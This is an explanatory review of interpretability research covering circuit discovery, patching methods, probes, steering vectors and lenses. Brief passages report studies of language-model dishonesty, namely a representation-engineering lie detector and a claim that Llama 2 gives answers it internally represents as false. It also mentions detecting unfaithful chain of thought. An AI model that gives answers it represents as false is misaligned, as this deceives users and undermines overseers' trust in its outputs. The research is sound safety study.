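Activation patching measures a component's total effect, including effects that pass through later components, while path patching isolates the connection from one component (the sender) to a later one (the receiver). Each component's input is the sum of all earlier outputs, so a researcher can subtract the sender's original output from the receiver's input and add the patched one, while every other component still receives the original. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extended the technique to any set of paths.

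Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a whole hypothesis about which properties of the input each component of a circuit depends on. If a head supposedly depends only on where the repeated name first appears, researchers can replace its activation with one from any other sentence whose repeated name first appears in the same position. They make such replacements throughout the model, and performance should hardly change if the hypothesis is right.

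### The indirect-object circuit

In late 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues explained in *Interpretability in the Wild* how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the task is to name the indirect object, the person who receives something. On 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

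The researchers worked backwards from the output. Using path patching, they replaced what each head sends directly to the logits with its activation on a sentence with three unrelated names, which has no right answer. Only a few heads mattered. They then looked for the heads that influence those heads, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes:

| Class of head | What it does in the example |
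|---|---|
| Previous token | Records, at the word after the first "John", that the previous word was "John" |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attends to the first one and records its position |
| Induction | At the second "John", uses the previous token heads' record to find the same position |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | At the last word, reads this record and turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
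| Name mover | At the last word, attends to "Mary" and raises her logit |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name if the name movers stop working |

In effect, the circuit finds the names, discounts the one that occurs twice, and copies the remaining one. To test the name movers' role, Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream at a name through each head's weights, as if the head attended to nothing else. That name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John", and to a lesser extent the name itself.

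Surprisingly, when the researchers ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They suspected that this redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Such redundancy can make an important component look dispensable when it is ablated.

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for judging a circuit. One of them, faithfulness, is whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model. To test this, they replaced the activations of all heads outside the circuit with averages and found that the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. But they left every MLP layer in place, and the model could not do the task when they ablated all the MLP layers after the first.

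Completeness asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms and either is enough. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful, but if a researcher disabled that mechanism in both the circuit and the model, the circuit would fail and the model would not. The test is therefore to remove the same set of heads K from both and compare the average logit differences F:

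incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

For random sets and for whole classes of heads, the gap was small. But when the researchers searched for the worst sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The third criterion, minimality, requires that every head be needed, and each one accounted for at least 1% of the logit difference in some test.

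A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came even closer to the full model's logit difference, within 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit, so it scored better on faithfulness. However, removing random sets of heads showed that it was incomplete.

The circuit also led the researchers to predict that repeating the right name as well as the wrong one would confuse the model, because it seemed to rely on detecting repeated names. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They admitted that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

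The task remains a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it to study why GPT-2 small gets some of these sentences wrong.

### Automating the search

Wang's team ran many of its experiments by hand. In April 2023, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for a circuit. Their algorithm, ACDC, treats a model as a graph in which each head and MLP layer has a connection to every later one. It works as follows:

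1. Start at the output and take one of the connections that lead into it.
2. Replace what passes along this connection with its value on a corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the output probabilities are from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Do the same for the other connections into the output, then for those into each earlier component.

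Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the divergence is currently 0.10. If cutting a connection raises the divergence to 0.12, ACDC removes the connection. If cutting the next one then raises the divergence to 0.30, ACDC keeps it.

The team tested ACDC on circuits that researchers had already found. One circuit handles prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and the earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. On the indirect-object task, ACDC found nine heads in eight minutes on one GPU. All nine belong to Wang's circuit, and together they are enough to do the task.

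But ACDC missed the negative name movers, as expected, since it searches for components that help with the task. With a much lower threshold, it found them, along with many heads that Wang's team had not reported.

The results also depended heavily on the settings. The table below compares two measures for deciding which connections to remove: the KL divergence and the task's own measure, such as the logit difference. Each number is the area under the ROC curve for how well ACDC separates connections in the known circuit from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

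| Task | KL divergence | Task's own measure |
|---|---|---|
| Completing Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Finding a later year | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Indirect object | 0.87 | 0.59 |

Conmy and colleagues caution that the known circuits are not fully reliable either. On their set of sentences, their version of Wang's circuit reached a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the whole model. They therefore also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, whose correct circuits are known. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly with corrupted inputs. On the indirect-object task, however, zeros gave much worse results than corrupted inputs. A person also still has to work out what each component in the circuit does.

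ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every connection it tests. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, the rate at which the chosen measure changes as an activation changes:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient on the clean prompt

If an activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference falls by 0.4 for each unit of increase, the estimated effect is 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients, are enough to estimate the effect of every connection in the model. The estimate is exact only if the effect grows in proportion to the change.

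In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (October 2023), Syed, Rager and Conmy applied attribution patching to the connections between components. It matched the known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, even though its estimates were rough. On the Python documentation task, they explained only 27% of the variation in the effects that real patching measured. It is odd that an approximation beat the more exact method, and errors in the known circuits may be part of the reason. Syed and colleagues recommend using attribution patching to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest. This combination did better than attribution patching alone.

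Researchers have since tried to improve the approximation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, describes a version that combines gradients from several points to find more faithful circuits. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for changes in the gradient.

### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

All these circuits came from small models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (July 2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tried the same techniques on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general and specialist knowledge, to study how Chinchilla gets from the text of the right answer to its letter, A, B, C or D. They did not study how it identifies the right answer.

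Smaller models cannot give the letter of the correct answer. A version with 7 billion parameters scored 26%, close to guessing, when it had to give the letter, but 32% when the researchers scored it on the answer text. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% with letters.

Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP, which makes 5,200 components. The researchers calculated each component's direct contribution to the right letter's logit and averaged it over 128 questions. 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. To check them, the researchers copied the activations of all 45 from a run on one question into a run on another. Chinchilla then mostly gave the letter that was right for the first question.

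The team sorted the heads by what they attend to. The correct letter heads attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. Others each attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right, so they could not choose the right answer on their own. A third group spreads its attention evenly over the letters, and a fourth seems to amplify information already at the last token.

The researchers then asked how the correct letter heads recognise the right letter. A head decides where to attend by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token. For these heads, three dimensions captured about 65% to 80% of the variation in the queries and keys, and patching only those three worked as well as patching the full vectors. The researchers guessed that the dimensions encode an item's place in a list, such as "second option", and tested this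 by changing the prompts:

- Replacing the line breaks between answers with full stops or semicolons made no real difference.
- With random letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss.
- With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct letter heads did not seem to contribute.

These heads therefore use a partly general signal for place in a list, together with something specific to the letters A to D.

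Lieberum and colleagues could not satisfactorily explain why the two components with the largest direct contributions had far smaller effects when patched individually. They identified some heads that collect information from the text of the right answer, but most of the circuit before that point remained unknown. They also did not study what the components do in ordinary text. They described their results as "relatively noisy and at times contradictory". They had found the important components in a large model fairly easily but had difficulty establishing what those components represent.

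### Testing a proposed algorithm in Alpaca

Two months earlier, a Stanford group had taken the opposite approach in *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023). They began with possible algorithms for a task and searched Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, for the variables those algorithms use. The task was to say whether an amount of money lies between two others, such as $3.50 between $2.00 and $5.00, and Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

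The search method, distributed alignment search, comes from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It can find a variable that is spread over many neurons. The method rotates the activation vector, swaps some of the rotated coordinates for those from another prompt, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation until the swaps change the model's answers as the algorithm predicts. Wu's version also learns how many coordinates each variable needs.

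For example, suppose the proposed variable is "the amount is above the lower bound". It is true for $3.50 between $2.00 and $5.00, but false for $3.00 between $4.00 and $8.00. Copying "false" from the second question into the first should change the answer from yes to no. The researchers swap the corresponding coordinates in Alpaca and check whether its answer also changes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the model and the algorithm agree. Even a random rotation scores above zero, because many swaps should leave the answer unchanged.

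| Variables in the proposed algorithm | Best accuracy | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the two bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of bounds as a single unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

All four algorithms would solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's answers alone could not distinguish them. The swaps clearly favour the two that check the amount against the bounds.

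A rotation matrix with 16.8 million adjustable entries might produce the desired answers whatever the model does, so the controls are important. The team trained a rotation with the bounds $5.49 and $8.49, then tested it with $2.51 and $5.51, and the accuracy did not drop. It also stayed high when they put irrelevant text before the question or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". When they ran the search on an untrained model with random weights, the best accuracy was 69%, about the same as always predicting the most common answer, and it fell to zero in the tests with changed prompts.

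The result is more precise than the one for Chinchilla, but the task is much simpler. This kind of search can also only confirm an algorithm somebody has already proposed, and finding a variable does not explain how the model computes it. Wu and colleagues note that a failed search would not prove that a variable is absent.

### When patching a direction misleads

In November 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that a search of this kind can find a direction that the model does not normally use. Patching along a direction v changes only the part of an activation that lies along it:

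patched activation = original + (source reading − original reading) × v

They illustrated the problem with a network that simply copies its input x. It has three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero. Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1:

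| Direction | Hidden units after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units together | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both patches change the output to 5, but the network normally passes its input through the third unit. The last patch works because the first unit differs between the two runs, and the combined direction carries this difference to the second unit, which is otherwise inactive.

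This can easily happen in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activations have no effect on the output. The researchers returned to the indirect-object task and chose an MLP layer that, according to Wang's team, contributes little to it. They measured how much of the logit difference each patch removed, so a score above 100% means the model tends to prefer the wrong name. Patching the whole layer scored −8%, but patching a single direction in it, found with distributed alignment search, scored 46.7%. When they removed the part of this direction that has no effect on the layer's output, the score fell to 13.5%.

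The method also found a single direction that passed the same check, in the residual stream between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. It scored 140.7%, and 127.5% after the same kind of removal. Makelov and colleagues concluded that patching a direction can work, especially in the residual stream, but that a change in the output is not enough evidence by itself.

In January 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues in the Stanford group rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that a model's activations naturally vary in directions that later parts ignore, so a faithful direction may also have a part with no effect. They applied the removal test to the third unit of the toy network, which the network does use. The patch then gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject that unit.

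The result of that calculation depends on whether the direction is rescaled. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Makelov's group rescales what is left to length 1. With rescaling, the patch on the third unit gives 5 again, contrary to a footnote in the reply that says rescaling would strengthen the objection. But the misleading direction then passes the test too, because removing the ineffective part leaves the same direction in both cases. The toy network therefore doesn't help decide whether the test is good.

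The reply's objection to the real experiment is stronger. The MLP direction that scored 46.7% changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure to find anything. Makelov's group had already pointed out that circuits often have several components contributing to the same signal, so three such shifts together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticised a second experiment, on factual recall, for training and testing each direction on the same single pair of facts.

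The two groups' measurements agree on the indirect-object task. The Stanford group's own experiments got an accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. Its Alpaca study had also searched the residual stream and tested its directions on new prompts, so the criticism applies less to that study than to a search without such checks.

### Attribution graphs

Heads and MLP layers are large units, and each may do several things at once, so later work used transcoders to trace circuits between learned features instead. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it takes an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output from a few active features. Researchers can therefore replace the MLP layers with transcoders and follow how the features in one layer affect those in the next.

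The result is an attribution graph, which covers a single prompt. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes its contents: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the candidates for the next token, and weighted connections between them. To calculate the connections, researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt, along with the scaling of the residual stream. Each feature's input, before its nonlinear step, is then a simple sum apart from constant terms:

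input to a feature = contributions from earlier features + contributions from the prompt's tokens + contributions from errors

The errors are whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. Including them makes the sum exact, but nobody can say what they represent. Researchers then remove the weak connections and group related features. Because the attention patterns stay fixed, the graph does not explain why a head attended to one token rather than another.

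In March 2025 Anthropic published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and the graph showed a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". They reported their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

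Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the output of every later MLP layer. This keeps the graphs small, but a feature can then supply a later layer's result directly and skip a step that the model takes. Georg Lange and colleagues argue in a 2026 post, cited in *Circuit-Diff* (2026), that training biases cross-layer transcoders towards unfaithful circuits.

Reading the graphs also takes a lot of human work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used language models to group and label the features. The annotations were useful, but the study covered only one model and 15 reference graphs, and the grouping ignored each feature's position in the network and its connections to other features. The same procedure works on graphs of ordinary neurons, so it could help researchers compare neurons and learned features as parts of a circuit.

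Other researchers use the shape of a graph without interpreting every feature. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studied models that answer questions from supplied documents. Correct answers tended to have deeper and better connected graphs than answers unfaithful to the documents, and the researchers trained a classifier to tell the two apart. *DifFRACT* (2026) extended attribution graphs to image generators, but each graph explains only one feature at one step of the process, not a whole image.

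### Training models to have smaller circuits

OpenAI has tried training models to have simpler circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025) criticised methods based on learned features because the circuits they find may partly reflect the researchers' choice of features as well as the model's own mechanisms. The OpenAI team instead trained transformers in which the great majority of weights are zero, so each component has only a few connections. For the same performance on a task, a sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, dense model that predicted text equally well.

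Weight-sparse models have so few connections that researchers can try to explain single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested this on two sparse models and two dense ones, including Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an interpretable role, far more than in the dense models. In a dense model, the same weight may take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

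However, a sparse model is a different model from the dense ones people use. The OpenAI team hopes to link the two by training a sparse model to match the internal representations of an existing dense one, so that it could serve as an interpretable replacement. Larger sparse models offered a better trade-off between ability and interpretability, but as of July 2026 researchers still had no way to divide a dense model's weights into parts as easy to interpret as those of a sparse model.

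## Reading and steering concepts as directions

Researchers who read and steer representations start with a chosen concept and find a direction for it inside the model, without explaining how the model's neurons, heads and weights produce that direction. Those who describe neurons, extract features or trace circuits start with what is inside the model and try to work out what it means.

### Building a probe and a steering vector

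A linear probe consists of a direction and a threshold. The simplest way to build one is from a difference of means. Suppose researchers want to detect true statements and each activation has only two numbers. They run the model on labelled examples and average the activations for each class. If the mean is (2, 1) for true statements and (0, 1) for false ones, the direction is

(2, 1) − (0, 1) = (2, 0)

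The midpoint of the two means, (1, 1), has a reading of 2 along this direction, so the threshold is 2. A new activation of (1.5, 3) has a reading of 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 3 = 3, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

Logistic regression, a more common method, finds the direction that best separates the labelled examples. Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth* that this may not be the direction along which the model stores the concept. Suppose an unrelated feature, such as whether the statement is about Europe, adds (1, 1) to the activation when it is present and subtracts it when absent. The true examples are then at (3, 2) and (1, 0), and the false ones at (1, 2) and (−1, 0). The class means are the same as before, but a true example and a false one now both have a reading of 2 along (2, 0). The direction (1, −1) is the better classifier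 here because it cancels out the unrelated feature and separates the classes perfectly, with readings of 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. It also puts (1.5, 3) on the false side. But truth still changes the activations along (2, 0), so the difference of means is the better choice for changing what the model treats as true.

To steer a model, researchers add a direction to its activations while it runs:

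steered activation = original + strength × direction

Adding (2, 0) at a strength of 1 to the average false statement gives the average true one. If later layers use this direction, the model should then treat a false statement as true. Bricken's group similarly fixed the Arabic feature at a high value, but the direction came from an SAE.

### The board inside an Othello model

A board game is a useful test of what a language model represents because the correct board state is always known, whereas it is hard to say what a model should represent when it reads ordinary text. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict legal next moves in Othello, in which players flip their opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own. The model trained on 20 million random games and saw only lists of moves, never the board or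 the rules. Its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the researchers removed all games that started with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the 27% for a transformer with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer, which can detect more complex patterns, got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% for random weights. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different disc. The model then mostly predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

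This looked like a counterexample to the idea that models represent features as directions, until *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the earlier probes had tested for the wrong concept. The model tracks whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. A black disc is therefore "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next, so a probe for "black" would have to reverse its reading every turn, which a single direction can't do. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", the accuracy of linear probes rose from 75% to 99.6%.

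Nanda's group could also edit the board by adding a probe's direction to the residual stream. After they flipped one disc this way, the model's predicted moves averaged 0.10 errors for the new board, compared with 2.72 without the edit. The earlier, more complicated editing method averaged 0.12.

Yet the board does not fully explain how the model chooses moves. Late in the game, the model often finds the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one where probes can read the whole board correctly. Editing the board still changes its predictions late in the game, so it probably uses the board alongside some simpler method. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler method may work then because most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. Othello has remained a test case, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) applied new probing methods to several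 other language models.

### Steering towards truthful answers

Kenneth Li, who led the first Othello study, next looked for a direction that would make a language model more truthful. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) ran LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, on 5,918 pairs of questions and answers from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a separate linear probe on the output of each attention head. Many of the probes were no better than guessing, but the best one told true answers from false ones 83.3% of the time.

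The researchers selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their outputs at every token the model generated:

shifted output = original + α × σ × direction

The direction points from the mean activation for false answers to the mean for true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, and α, set to 15, controls the strength. This takes almost no extra computation because it amounts to adding one fixed vector in each layer.

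A model could be perfectly truthful by always answering "I have no comment", so the main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, this score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%. The improvement was smaller for LLaMA-7B itself in a comparison where each method could use 5% of the questions:

| Method | Score |
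|---|---|
| No change | 30.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1% |
| Steering | 43.5% |
| Examples in the prompt | 49.5% |
| Steering and examples | 51.4% |

Putting examples in the prompt worked better than steering, and combining the two worked only slightly better than the examples alone. Steering also raised the model's loss on ordinary web text from 2.16 to 2.48, and at higher strengths the model declined to comment more often. However, without further adjustment, the same directions also raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on benchmarks other than TruthfulQA, from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU and from 46.6% to 51.3% on a set of real search queries.

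As in the example with two numbers, a good direction for detecting a concept can be a poor one for steering. In a separate test, Li and colleagues compared ways of choosing the direction. The difference of means brought the score to 42.3%, but the direction the probe used to classify answers brought it to only 34.8%, compared with 31.2% for a random direction.

### Steering with a pair of prompts

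Inference-time intervention needs labelled data, although a few dozen examples may be enough. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, needed only two short prompts. Their method, activation addition, works as follows:

1. Run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and record the residual stream at a chosen layer.
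2. Subtract one set of activations from the other to get a steering vector.
3. Multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it at that layer while the model processes the user's prompt.

With the love vector, a model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

In their most detailed experiment, the researchers steered GPT-2 XL towards weddings. When they added the vector at layer 6, more than 90% of the model's completions contained words related to weddings, compared with about 2% without it. The model also became better at predicting sentences about weddings and predicted unrelated sentences about as well as before. The method was less effective for other topics. With single-word prompts, steering usually raised the share of completions about the chosen topic by 5% to 20%, but it failed for art.

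A 2024 revision of the paper tested whether steering could make text less toxic. For OPT, another open model from Meta, the average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but the text became less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. Trying to reduce toxicity through the prompt raised the score to 0.200. Turner and colleagues had shown that one could steer a model with very little computation, but the useful effects were modest.

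### Representation engineering

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., October 2023) combined reading and steering in one programme and applied it to honesty, morality, emotion, power-seeking and other concepts. To find a concept's direction, Zou and colleagues collected activations for pairs of prompts that differ in the concept, took the difference within each pair, and kept the first principal component of the differences. Between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough.

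To find a direction for honesty, the researchers gave a model true statements and told it to be either honest or dishonest. The direction could be used to identify which instruction the model had received in more than 90% of new examples. The researchers turned it into a lie detector by adding up its readings over 20 middle layers. The detector flagged lies and made-up answers, but also phrases like "say that I did better", where the model was only discussing a lie. A similar detector for immorality responded to "use the gun" in harmless text. Such detectors may therefore partly pick up what a text is about, regardless of what the model intends.

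Zou and colleagues also tested Llama 2 chat models on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The 70-billion-parameter model gave the true answer the highest probability 29.9% of the time, while a truthfulness direction in its activations identified the true answer 69.8% of the time. They attribute most of this gap to dishonesty, meaning that the model gives answers it represents as false. But the models may be imitating misconceptions common in their training text. Asking the same model to rate how truthful each answer was raised its accuracy to 59.2%, so prompting alone could recover much of the information.

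They then steered the models towards honesty. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the accuracy was:

| Method | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 35.9% |
| A variant of activation addition | 38.8% |
| One fixed direction | 42.4% |
| A new direction for each input | 54.0% |
| Small trained changes to the weights | 47.5% |

Getting a new direction for each input requires running the model on that input with both an honest and a dishonest instruction, which more than triples the computation. The last method trains small additional weight matrices to imitate the effect of steering, so it adds almost no computation when the model runs.

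Zou's group proposed four tests of whether a direction represents a concept: whether it predicts the concept, whether adding it changes the model's behaviour, whether removing it makes the model worse at tasks that need the concept, and whether putting it back after researchers remove the concept completely restores the ability. They applied the first three to utility, meaning how desirable a situation is. The direction from logistic regression predicted utility most accurately, but adding or subtracting it hardly changed what the model wrote. Another direction, based on a difference between prompts, worked well for both prediction and steering, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy, presumably because the model had the same information elsewhere.

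### Directions for true and false statements

A direction that separates honest from dishonest instructions, or good from bad answers to trick questions, might not represent truth itself. Marks and Tegmark therefore studied how Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters represent simple statements that are uncontroversially true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam".

One concern was that a probe might detect probable text rather than truth, since true statements are usually more probable than false ones. This pattern does not hold for negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country. For statements that a Spanish word does not mean a given English one, the correlation between truth and probability was −0.89. Probes trained to detect probable text did worse than chance on these statements,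 whereas probes trained on both ordinary and negated statements about cities generalised well. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean in English.

The smaller models had a less general representation of truth. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true was opposite for statements that one number is larger than another and statements that one is smaller. The 70-billion-parameter model had a common direction for both kinds of statement.

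To test whether the models used these directions, Marks and Tegmark asked them to label translations as true or false and added or subtracted a direction at the end of each statement. A score of 0 means that this had no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled a false statement as true with as much confidence as a genuinely true one, or the reverse. The probes in this table learned from statements about cities and their negations:

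| Model and change | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, false to true | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 13B, true to false | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 70B, false to true | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 70B, true to false | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Both kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well, but the difference of means usually had a much larger effect, especially in the smaller model. This was the best evidence in 2023 that a model's judgements depend on a direction for truth. But a direction for probable text also had a surprisingly large effect, scoring 0.70 for changing false to true in the smaller model, perhaps because true translations are also more probable. Because the statements were all uncontroversial, the study couldn't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

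### Searching for knowledge without labels

All these probes depend on examples that someone has labelled or designed, which is a problem if researchers want to find out what a model knows about questions they can't answer themselves. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

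Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and likewise for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

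consistency loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)²

If p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04, for a total of 0.05. The confidence term is necessary because a probe that always output 0.5 would be perfectly consistent. With this term, that probe's total loss is 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrong answers to other questions in the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy did not fall. The method seemed to recover knowledge that the model's answers did not reflect. However, the loss is the same if the probe swaps true and false throughout, so the researchers used the test labels to decide which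 was which.

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. They proved that a probe can achieve zero loss by dividing the questions into any two groups, even if the groups have nothing to do with truth. For every question in the first group, the probe gives the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0, and it does the reverse in the second group.

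The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, so the Google researchers tested whether it does, using Chinchilla. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. In a substantial share of training runs, CCS instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

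In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". CCS learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a model trained to follow instructions, the result was this clear only when the prompt stated her opinion more emphatically and repeated it. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, and CCS still learned her opinion on the relevant questions in almost half of the training runs.

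Ordinary PCA on the differences within each pair gave similar results to CCS throughout, which suggests that the consistency loss contributed little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the word "Yes" or "No", but doesn't ensure that the next most prominent one is knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated unsupervised methods to have a similar problem, because a model can represent a character's beliefs as well as its own knowledge.

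### Reading intermediate layers as tokens

Probes need a concept to look for, but activations can also be read without one, by turning them into tokens as the model does at its last layer. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, multiplies an intermediate layer's residual stream by the model's final matrix to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. This assumes that every layer uses the same directions for the same things. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that this assumption often fails. For BLOOM and OPT, the logit lens's top prediction was often just the current input token in more than half of the layers.

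Their tuned lens first translates the activation h into the form that the last layer uses:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

They train a separate matrix A and vector b for each layer, so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues also found that directions that strongly influenced the tuned lens tended to strongly influence the model's output. They could detect prompts containing malicious instructions, often with near-perfect accuracy, by tracking how the predictions changed from layer to layer.

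Because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, it tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate results the model works out first. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced an alternative, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. This is the J-lens that Shone and Dunlap used to interpret what neurons write.

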